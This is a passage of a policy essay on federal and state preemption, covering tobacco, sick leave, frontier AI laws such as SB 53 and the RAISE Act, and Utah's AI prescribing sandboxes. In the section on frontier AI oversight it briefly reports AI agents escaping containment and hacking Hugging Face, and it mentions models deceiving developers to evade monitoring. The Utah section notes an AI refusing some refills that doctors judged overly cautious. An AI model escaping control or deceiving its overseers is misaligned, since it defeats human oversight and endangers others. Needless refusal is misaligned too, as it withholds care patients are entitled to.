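| Pesticides (model state bill) | Regulate sale or use | Spray their own land; pay others to spray | The EPA-approved label | Suits over design remain; suits over missing health warnings mostly do not | Loss of the ordinance |
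| Cell antennas (federal law) | Refuse an antenna over emissions; charge high fees; delay | Waive fees; lease poles cheaply | The FCC's 1996 exposure limits | Courts have blocked suits over phones that meet the limits | A court order to issue the permit |
| Ride-hailing (Texas) | Regulate the companies | Subsidize rides; contract for large events | State permit, insurance and background checks | Companies must carry insurance | Loss of the ordinance |
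| Self-driving cars (Texas) | Regulate how the cars operate | Buy rides; collect complaints | Very little until 2026, then a state permit | Injury suits remain | Loss of the ordinance |
| Data centers (Montana) | Restrict computing without a compelling reason | Offer land, tax breaks and fast permits | A risk policy that nobody has to file | Probably unchanged | Probably loss of the rule |
| AI (2025 House bill) | Enforce most AI rules for ten years | Enforce laws that help AI; subsidize it | None | Ordinary suits probably remain; new liability statutes do not | An unenforceable rule |

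Outside gun law, a city that defies the ban usually loses only its ordinance.

### Three kinds of replacement

Under null preemption, which *Tracking Preemption* (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2025) calls "vacuum" preemption, the higher government blocks lower governments' rules without replacing them. The 2025 House bill is the purest example, and state gun laws do the same on any subject the state doesn't regulate. Texas came close with self-driving cars for eight years, until its permit system took effect.

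In other cases the higher government sets a real standard and then lets it go out of date. EPA and the FCC had more expertise than any town when they approved Roundup's label and set the limits for antennas. Courts later faulted the reasoning behind EPA's newer review and the FCC's decision to keep its limits, but neither ruling gave towns or states more power. Buzbee proposed in *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship* (2009) that judges examine the facts behind an agency's claim to displace state law. The agency would have to invite public comment, offer evidence and answer contrary evidence. This would be a useful check on new claims, such as the FCC's 2018 fee limits. It would do less about the antenna limits, because Congress itself barred towns from setting stricter ones.

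Finally, a legislature can trade preemption for a standard that people wanted. Seattle and Minneapolis gave up the power to set driver pay, and drivers in the rest of Washington and Minnesota got a minimum they had not had. Such a trade requires a local government with something to give up, which is why the cities' earlier ordinances mattered so much.

Texas moved from almost no standard for self-driving cars to a weak one after the cars caused problems. A traded standard can become outdated, although Washington reduced that risk by raising its pay rates with inflation every year. A duty to review the standard is a weaker protection, as EPA's late pesticide reviews show.

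### What lower governments lose, and what promotion gives back

Preemption affects each part of safety capacity differently. It also removes the chance to try a rule and see what happens.

*Information.* A ban on local rules usually removes a local government's power to demand information from companies. Austin has to rely on 3-1-1 calls and its own departments to learn what self-driving cars do on its streets. Promotion can restore some access, since a city that pays for a service can ask for data. The Florida cities that subsidized Uber got trip data this way, but only for trips they paid for, and the data did not cover crashes or assaults.

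Preemption does not eliminate existing jobs, but a council has little reason to hire experts on a subject it cannot regulate. In Memphis, by contrast, the county health department already enforced the Clean Air Act when xAI's turbines arrived, so it had people who could write emission limits, although they wrote them late. Promotion also creates government jobs, but mostly for people whose task is to make a project succeed. Some of them do check on companies. The Texas comptroller's auditors, for example, found many data centers breaking the conditions of their tax break, but those conditions do not cover the safety of anything inside the buildings.

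California had the legal power to suspend Cruise's permits, while an Austin school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road at certain hours. Local governments can recover some of this power through contracts. Arlington capped its vans at 35 miles per hour this way, and a New York school district held Sprint to a stricter emission limit, but such terms bind only the company that signs. Governments have rarely used their larger subsidies to secure safety measures. Virginia asks mainly for investment and jobs in return for its data-center tax exemption, and it could also require safety measures.

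*Liability.* Most bans on local ordinances do not restrict lawsuits, but there are serious exceptions. Congress barred most suits against gun makers, and the Supreme Court's Roundup decision eliminated the claim that Durnell had won. Promoting a technology does not strengthen liability and may weaken it further, since a state can also promote a technology by shielding its makers from suits.

*Experiment.* Texas ended its cities' trials of ride-hailing rules before they produced any results, while cities elsewhere were free to experiment with subsidies and published what they learned. A law that allows only promotion therefore produces evidence mostly about promotion. After ten years, legislators may know what a subsidized ride costs but not whether a safety rule would have worked. They may then treat that lack of evidence as a reason to keep the ban on local rules.

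### Paid sick leave and deaths

Wolf, Montez and Monnat (2022), in *U.S. State Preemption Laws and Working-Age Mortality*, made one of the few attempts to count the deaths caused by preemption. They studied state laws that stop cities from raising the minimum wage or requiring employers to provide paid sick leave. For each county and quarter from 1999 to 2019, they related the number of deaths from suicide, homicide, drug overdose, alcohol poisoning and transport accidents to the local minimum wage and the hours of sick leave required by law. Their model controls for fixed differences between places and for changes that affected the whole country at once.

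Sick-leave requirements were associated with fewer deaths, and the association was statistically significant for suicide and homicide among men and for homicide and alcohol-related deaths among women. Wolf and colleagues then used the model to predict that deaths from these causes might fall by more than 5 percent if large central cities in states that ban such local requirements could require 40 hours of paid sick leave a year. Their own summary, *Allowing Cities to Mandate Employer Paid Sick Leave Could Reduce Deaths*, puts the reduction at over 7.5 percent for 2019, and Public Health Post's *Preemption or Premonition?* reports up to 10 percent among 21 counties.

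All three figures are predictions, and nobody has yet observed such a fall in deaths after a repeal. If *D* people would die in the places under the ban, a share *p* of those places would adopt the rule, and the rule cuts deaths by a fraction *e*, then the ban causes *D* × *p* × *e* deaths. The prediction assumes that every county it covers would adopt the rule, so *p* is 1. If only half would, and they have about half the deaths, a 5 percent reduction becomes 2.5 percent. The value of *e* comes from places that chose to require sick leave, and those places may also have been improving in other ways.

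Douglas Wolf, the study's lead author, later gave a reason to think *e* might be smaller in states with a ban. In *State policies that promote, and that inhibit, improved public health* (2022), Wolf found that sick-leave requirements gave more workers access to leave. But bans on local requirements, and "right-to-work" laws that weaken unions, may have the opposite effect. Studies that leave those laws out may therefore overstate a requirement's effect.

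Philadelphia's estimate of 541 deaths from the state's ban on local gun rules uses the same kind of calculation and has the same weaknesses. The problem is worse for a new technology. There is no good estimate of *e* for a law on frontier AI, and it will be impossible to get one if Congress bars such laws.

### Tobacco, before and after repeal

Tobacco offers evidence that the technology cases lack, because states have preempted local smoking rules for four decades and have repealed many of those preemption laws. The tobacco industry began asking states to override local rules in 1985. In public, companies and their allies said they wanted a "level playing field" for businesses in different towns. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) reports that in internal documents they worried that strong smoke-free laws would make smoking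 less acceptable and reduce sales. Like Uber, the industry also had more influence in state capitals than in town halls.

Mowery and colleagues compared the 18 states that preempted local smoking rules at the end of 2001 with the rest. Preempting states averaged 35 local smoking ordinances and the others averaged 81, but the numbers varied so much within each group that the difference was not statistically significant. Indoor workers in preempting states were less likely to have a smoke-free workplace, after adjustment for state smoking laws, cigarette taxes and spending on tobacco control, but this difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06).

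The clearest difference was that smokers in preempting states were less likely to support smoke-free rules. Mowery and colleagues suggest that debating a local ordinance and then living under it changes people's minds, so a state ban on ordinances also prevents that change. This is plausible, but a single survey cannot rule out that states whose smokers were already more opposed to smoke-free rules were more likely to pass the ban. Pagán and colleagues found that states that preempt local rules on sick leave, food, tobacco and guns differ from other states in their economic, political and health conditions, so any comparison between states has this problem.

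Mowery and colleagues describe an Oregon study with a better design. Oregon barred new local smoking rules but let towns keep the stricter ones they already had. Nonsmoking restaurant and bar workers had more of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their bodies in towns barred from adopting new rules than in towns that had kept theirs. The towns that acted early may have differed in other ways, but a chemical marker of smoke exposure measures the rule's effect much more directly than a survey answer or a death rate does.

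Delaware repealed its ban in 2002, and eight other states had repealed theirs at least in part by the end of 2011. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) tracks the 18 states that preempted smoke-free workplace rules at some point between 1999 and 2021. During preemption, about 0.37 fewer counties per state passed such a rule each year. The association was weaker for the share of counties than for the number (*p* = 0.064).

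Local responses to repeal varied widely. Illinois had two new local workplace laws while its ban was in force and 27 afterward. Mississippi, which had preempted only rules on government buildings, went from 13 to 55. Iowa had two after repeal, and Nevada and Rhode Island had none. Some states passed a statewide smoke-free law when they repealed the ban, leaving towns little to add. Smoke-free laws were also spreading across the country in those years, so repeal probably did not cause all of the increase in Illinois and Mississippi.

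About half of the local governments in preempting states stayed active despite the bans, often by regulating parks, transit stops or e-cigarettes that the state law did not mention. California's 1994 workplace law had 16 loopholes, and by 2018 local governments had closed an average of six. But richer, whiter and more urban places did most of this, so local power left some residents with less protection than others. This is an argument for a strong state rule, but one that sets a minimum local governments can exceed.

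Repeal has not ended tobacco preemption either. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* found that seven more states introduced or expanded limits on local rules when they rewrote their laws on the minimum age for buying tobacco, bringing the total from 19 to 26. Repeal is rare in other areas of law. *Five Year Review* (Bauer and Herpolsheimer, 2025) tracked more than ten areas from 2019 to 2024. Only two states reduced the number of areas they preempted, and the average rose from three to four.

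The tobacco record suggests that towns can resume regulating quickly if the people who know the subject are still there. Health departments and anti-smoking groups kept working while states barred local smoking rules, and they probably had ordinances ready. AI oversight is much newer. If Congress suspended state AI laws for ten years, or even three, the few state officials who work on them would leave for other work, and states would have to start again.

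### Who oversees frontier AI now

California has the most experience. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it could soon kill or badly hurt someone. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The largest developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are valuable because companies may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it.

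Most of this information stays inside government. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack. The office will publish anonymous annual summaries starting in 2027.

SB 53's first big test came in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, blamed Governor Newsom for vetoing the stronger SB 1047 in 2024. A likely explanation comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with the June draft in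 Congress. For some kinds of incident, the state definitions require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The June draft did not, so it might have covered the hack. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the states include.

California reacted within weeks. In September Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organizations to assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. That month the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited attempts to use AI to make bioweapons and agents that had defeated companies' security. Newsom also convened four outside experts, who advised the state on a November report. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers, require independent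 testing throughout a model's development, and widen incident reporting. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The legislature has not acted on these recommendations. Under the FRONTIER Act, California could not enforce the wider incident reports or the outside testing, at least where they concerned catastrophic risk.

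New York put its Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers, in charge of overseeing frontier developers. The RAISE Act lets the department write some rules and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and keep the state informed of their owners. Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline and also requires audits. Both states can fine a company up to $3 million for repeat violations.

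The main federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and develops ways to measure their risks. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate, and developers work with the center voluntarily. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the center's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. The June draft would have authorized ten times as much each year and moved the center out of the standards institute so it could act as a regulator. Trump's 2026 order also put the National Security Agency in charge of voluntary tests of what new models can do in cyberattacks.

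### Whether expertise belongs in Washington

Bullock makes the strongest case for federal oversight, arguing that within ten years, and possibly within two, AI could create national security problems serious enough to call for substantial regulation. Because agencies need years to build the skills to regulate AI, Bullock argues that Congress should start now. Bullock expects the federal government to do this work because it has far more money, staff and experience with complicated rules than any state, and because states cannot realistically run national security projects.

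Bullock's main example is the Illinois audit law, which requires auditors to be competent and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no agency explicit power to define these requirements. The AI company also chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors would compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit would discourage a company from hiring an auditor that approves everything. Under the June draft, federal rules would have covered auditors' conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for each audit.

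Bullock finds a similar weakness in California. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a short, general description of how it manages risk, and the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that its competitors provide. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill set no particular standards for these documents. New York might be able to ask for more under its rulemaking power, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

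Part of this criticism concerns how legislators wrote the laws rather than what states can do. A statute can give a state agency rulemaking power, and two months after Bullock's article appeared, California passed laws on certifying safety assessors and registering auditors. California also differs from Illinois because, by the governor's count, it has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. That gives the state a strong legal claim to regulate them and a large pool of people to hire.

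Hiring is still difficult. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere, reports that one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. Federal agencies lose people to the same companies, so Bullock's point about capacity depends on whether Congress would pay enough to keep them.

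Defenders of state laws argue that Washington has mostly followed the states. Bullock agrees that parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that its main duties closely tracked the California, New York and Illinois laws. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government checks the claims. Legislators can then write stricter rules with a better idea of what works. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also calls required transparency the right place to start, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

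The two arguments are about different kinds of work. A legislature can write a disclosure law with a few good advisers and can then learn from its mistakes, as California did after the Hugging Face hack. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon requires secure facilities, classified information and dozens of specialists, and here Bullock is right. States are good at writing disclosure laws but are unlikely to do this testing well. The federal government can test models without stopping states from writing disclosure laws.

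Bullock's argument also depends on the agency doing its job. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who would oversee the new rules, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but still thinks the legal powers are worth having in case a later crisis changes the administration's mind. That is a reasonable bet if states can keep acting in the meantime, but barring them from acting would make it much worse.

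### When preemption could add to total capacity

Preemption raises total capacity only if the higher government builds more than the lower ones lose. The earlier cases suggest several conditions for AI:

- Congress has to fund the agency. An authorization such as the June draft's $100 million a year only permits the spending, and Congress decides each year how much to provide.
- State duties should continue until the federal ones start, which the FRONTIER Act does not ensure.
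- The federal rules should cover everything that the state rules covered, so that nobody loses the duty to report an incident merely because the model is too small.
- States should receive the reports, as they could under the FRONTIER Act.
- Preemption should lapse if the agency stops updating its rules. Without that, a federal standard for AI could go the way of the antenna limits, and much faster, since models change in months.

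Even if Congress met all these conditions, it could create the same agency and still leave state laws in place. Developers would then deal with several offices, but the extra work seems small for incident reports. A company that prepares one good report within New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. The burden would be larger if states required different tests or different changes to the same model.

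Preemption therefore adds to capacity mainly when it is traded for a strong federal agency that Congress would not otherwise create. Bullock would accept a narrow version of preemption on those terms. The trade looks better the less Congress would do without it and the less states would do on their own. As of 2026, Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, which supports making the trade, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, so the trade would give up more.

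## Where risky AI deployment goes when restrictions are barred

In 2016 Uber moved its self-driving cars from California to Arizona to avoid a permit. If Congress had barred states from requiring permits, Uber would have had no reason to move, which is a fair argument for preemption. But the ban would also have stopped California from making any company report how often its cars needed human help, while both states could still have paid Uber to come.

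### An illustrative model

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose a company can earn 10 in state A and 8 in state B. State A requires safeguards that cost the company 4 and reduce the expected harm to residents from 5 to 1. State B requires none, so the expected harm there is 5.

If the company can enter only one state, it picks B, where it earns 8 instead of 6. If Congress bars states from requiring safeguards, the company picks A, where it earns 10 instead of 8, unless B offers a subsidy of more than 2. The expected harm is 5 either way, but A's residents bear it instead of B's.

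A company that enters both states causes harm of 6 before the ban (1 in A and 5 in B) and 10 after it. The table also includes a federal floor that requires the safeguards everywhere, assuming they cost the same and work as well in B as in A.

| Rule | Where a company that can enter one state goes | Harm | Harm if it enters both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only A requires safeguards | B (8 against 6) | 5 | 6 |
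| No state may require them | A (10 against 8) | 5 | 10 |
| A federal floor requires them | A (6 against 4) | 1 | 2 |

A ban on local restrictions and a minimum standard both stop lax rules from attracting companies and lead them to choose the bigger market, but only the minimum standard keeps the safeguards.

In this example the safeguards cost as much as the harm they prevent, so the company gains as much from the ban as residents lose. If the safeguards cost 2 and the company enters both states, the ban would do more harm than good. If they cost 6, the ban's benefits would exceed its harm, but the company would keep the savings while residents still bore the harm.

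The ban also makes it more expensive for a state to get safeguards by contract. Before the ban, a subsidy of just over 2 would have brought the company to A with its safeguards in place. After the ban the company can earn 10 in A without them, so A has to pay more than 4 to get the same result.

The model's main prediction, that a ban raises total harm, depends on several assumptions. If A's safeguards do little, the ban saves the company money and does almost no harm to residents. A company may also keep its safeguards without a local rule because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity, or because its insurer requires them. A ban on local rules therefore matters most where liability is weak, as it is for gun makers.

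Harm can also cross state lines. If a product released in B hurts people in A, A's rules protect its residents only from companies that operate in A. The model also assumes a company can offer different versions in different states. If a software company instead builds one version to satisfy A, it protects people in B as well, and harm is 2 before the ban and 10 after it, a bigger increase than in the table.

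### How much subsidies and rules move companies

Most companies that receive subsidies would have chosen the same location without them. Bartik reviewed 34 estimates and found that typical incentives change between 2 and 25 percent of location decisions, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* Bartik (2018) warned in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* that many of the studies overestimate the effect, so the true share may be near the bottom of that range.

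Large deals that states negotiate with single firms matter more. Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, modeled them as an auction in which states bid for a company. According to a Microeconomic Insights summary of the research, also titled *Bidding for Firms*, about half of the firms would have located elsewhere if no state had offered such a subsidy. The two findings are compatible because these deals are bigger than typical incentives and Slattery asked what would happen if every state stopped bidding at once.

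Slattery also found that the bidding raises the combined gains of firms and states by less than 5 percent compared with a ban on subsidies, and firms receive all of the gains. States paid firms $40 billion to produce $13 billion of gains. If Congress barred states from competing through lax rules, they would have to compete with money, and this evidence suggests companies would keep most of it.

A state might accept this in exchange for wider economic growth. In *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives*, Slattery and Zidar found some direct job gains from attracting a firm, but no strong evidence that deals with single firms produce wider growth.

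Data centers may be an exception to Bartik's range. Virginia's auditors estimated that 90 percent of the data center investment that received the state's sales-tax exemption would not have come without it. The estimate is plausible for a tax break this large on equipment that can go almost anywhere, but part of the evidence came from the industry. Data center representatives unanimously told the auditors that ending the exemption would hurt the state, according to News-Press NOW.

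The best research on whether companies move to places with weaker rules concerns pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, counties that fail federal air standards must impose stricter rules on factories. Becker and Henderson (2000), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries*, found that failing the standards reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45 percent. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, estimated that over fifteen years these counties lost about 590,000 jobs in those industries compared with counties that met the standards. Some of the jobs moved to the other counties, so the national loss was smaller.

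Companies also moved some production abroad. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that American multinationals subject to the stricter rules increased their foreign assets by about 5 percent and their foreign output by about 9 percent. These companies did not favor poor countries, where rules were presumably weakest. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review of this research, concluded that strict rules have small effects on trade, jobs and plant location, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

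Strict rules therefore drive some companies away, particularly those that can ship their product from anywhere and spend a lot on compliance. A steel mill can move to the next county and keep its customers, but a robotaxi company that leaves a city loses its customers there. So the pollution research is probably a better guide to where companies build data centers than to where they offer AI services.

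### Which AI uses depend on location

*Physical systems.* Robotaxis and delivery robots have to operate where their customers are, and most of the harm they cause happens there. A state can therefore protect its residents by restricting them, and a company that dislikes the rules has to give up that state's market. Waymo accepted California's permits and kept two-thirds of its cars there in 2025, which fits the model's case of a company that enters both states.

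Medicine, law and therapy work similarly, because states license their providers and generally apply the rules of the state where the patient or client is. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from using AI to provide therapy. The Associated Press reported the next month that some therapy app companies had blocked users in states with such bans, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for the law to become clearer.

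Companies now start in the few states that allow them to operate. A ban on state restrictions would probably leave them little reason to start in Utah, which has about 3.5 million people, when they could start in Texas or California. More people would get the service sooner, and a mistake in an early version would also reach more people.

A company can offer a chatbot from anywhere, so the people it puts at risk may not live in the state where it has its offices or servers. A strict state can still regulate sales to its residents, and the company can comply, block those residents or make a separate version for them. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, and restored it four weeks later after adding privacy notices and an age check. Italy got these changes partly because it is a large market, and a small state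 might lose the service instead.

Model training raises the same problem as xAI's data center in Memphis. A state that restricted training within its borders would probably lose the investment without making its residents safer. A state law that covers every developer selling in the state avoids this problem. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on the largest models, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Senator Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters.

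Smith & Wesson left Massachusetts over a state bill that restricted making guns there rather than selling them to residents. For AI, whether a rule covers making a product or selling it may matter more than how strict the rule is.

Several of the model's predictions have no evidence from AI yet. Congress has never barred state AI rules, so nobody has seen whether companies would respond by moving to the largest markets or dropping their safeguards. Colorado's AI Act might have shown whether a strict law drives companies out, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. There also seems to be no study of whether subsidies change where companies deploy AI, rather than where they build data centers. New York could provide a useful test if it dropped its requirement for a person behind the wheel, because Waymo has already shown interest in the state.

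### Sandboxes in Utah and Texas

A regulatory sandbox promotes a technology, but the state can attach conditions. The Utah Code defines Utah's version as an agreement that permits the use of AI despite a law that might interfere with it. The agreement can reduce fines and require reports and safeguards.

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the program. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign each agreement. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. The state can end it at any time for any reason. Companies in the medical pilots must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and patients can still sue.

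The sandbox in the 2025 Texas AI act lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months. During a test, state agencies may not fine a company or revoke its license for breaking a rule the state has waived. The company must report every quarter on how its system performs, how it is reducing risks and what consumers think. Texas cannot waive the act's own prohibitions, such as the one on developing AI to encourage suicide.

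According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, Arizona and Delaware also have sandboxes, and in both states, as in Texas, it remains unsettled who oversees AI used in medical care. In September 2025 Senator Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, much longer than Utah or Texas allows.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's first medical pilot was with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The pilot covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, but excludes controlled substances. The AI checks the patient's identity, asks about side effects and looks for drug interactions. It must refer complicated cases to a doctor.

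The agreement loosens supervision in three phases. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Then the AI sends renewals itself, and doctors review them soon afterward. Finally, doctors check random samples. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often its doctors agree with the AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

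Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On April 20, 2026, it recommended suspending the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that a refill requires a new clinical judgment, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

State officials refused the next day, mainly because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That reason was sound for the pilot's first phase, but the board's objection applies mostly to the later ones. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and complained in a footnote that the board should have acted in a public meeting. The board is only advisory and could not stop the pilot. The office has since set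 up a working group with the board.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases during the first five months. The first doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the renewals. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of those.

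For every 1,000 requests, these figures imply 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would have questioned about 65 of them, and about 22 would have had neither doctor's approval. In the last phase, most of those 22 would go to the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them.

The 97 percent figure is also biased in the AI's favor. Second doctors reviewed only the cases where the first doctor disagreed with the AI, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send them some of the cases where the first doctor agreed. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

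The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone cannot show that the tool is safe to use without a doctor, because a refill request may be when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse. This is the strongest criticism of the pilot's design, because a doctor who sees only what the AI collected can miss the same thing the AI missed. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, later listed better records requirements among the pilot's improvements.

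After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office also did not yet have good evidence of benefits.

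The pilot could originally move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total. The office now requires 250 in each group of drugs, as well as its own approval. This is an improvement, because an AI that handles blood pressure pills well may not handle antidepressants well. But 250 cases are too few to rule out rare errors. Even if a group passes 250 renewals without a serious error, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/250, or 1.2 percent, by the reasoning Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths. The office also removed the headache medicine butalbital and the heart drug flecainide from the list.

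In the fall of 2026 Utah went further and let an AI write initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's app prescribes creams and gels to adults with mild or moderate acne. It costs from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor will approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with 500 patients, the AI will prescribe by itself and a doctor will review its decisions daily. Doctors will then check a weekly sample until the pilot ends in October 2027.

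The office describes stricter entry conditions for pilots of this kind, under which two independent doctors must at first approve each prescription. The AI can prescribe alone only after it has agreed with them at least 95 percent of the time and missed none of its mandatory safety stops over hundreds of cases. Nolla says that doctors have already agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations. Acne creams are a sensible place to start, since a bad choice rarely does lasting damage.

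Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might be a medical device that needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission. If so, the system would face a federal check that Utah cannot remove.

The pilots have attracted companies to Utah. By the time of the slides, the office had about 40 new proposals. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose the state partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox". Another founder noted that Texas and Wyoming have similar programs. Doctronic accepted monthly reports and a doctor's approval of every renewal, far more than the $150 permit that Uber refused in California, so its choice does not show that companies prefer weak supervision.

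The office that supervises the companies must also foster innovation, so it has a reason to want the pilots to succeed. Outside reviewers and the medical board's working group partly correct for this. Even so, Utah has learned much more about Doctronic than Austin has about Waymo, and Utah could tighten the conditions within months.

That leverage comes from the rule the state agreed to waive. Doctronic agreed to send reports because Utah law otherwise reserves refills for licensed professionals. The office says most of its pilots are in medicine partly because medicine is among the most heavily regulated activities in the state. The 2025 House ban would probably have left the licensing rule alone, since it applies to anyone without a license, whether or not they use AI. But the ban would have blocked most new state rules written for AI, which states could otherwise have offered to waive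 in exchange for reports. No state requires a license to train or release a frontier model, so a sandbox gives frontier developers little reason to accept supervision.
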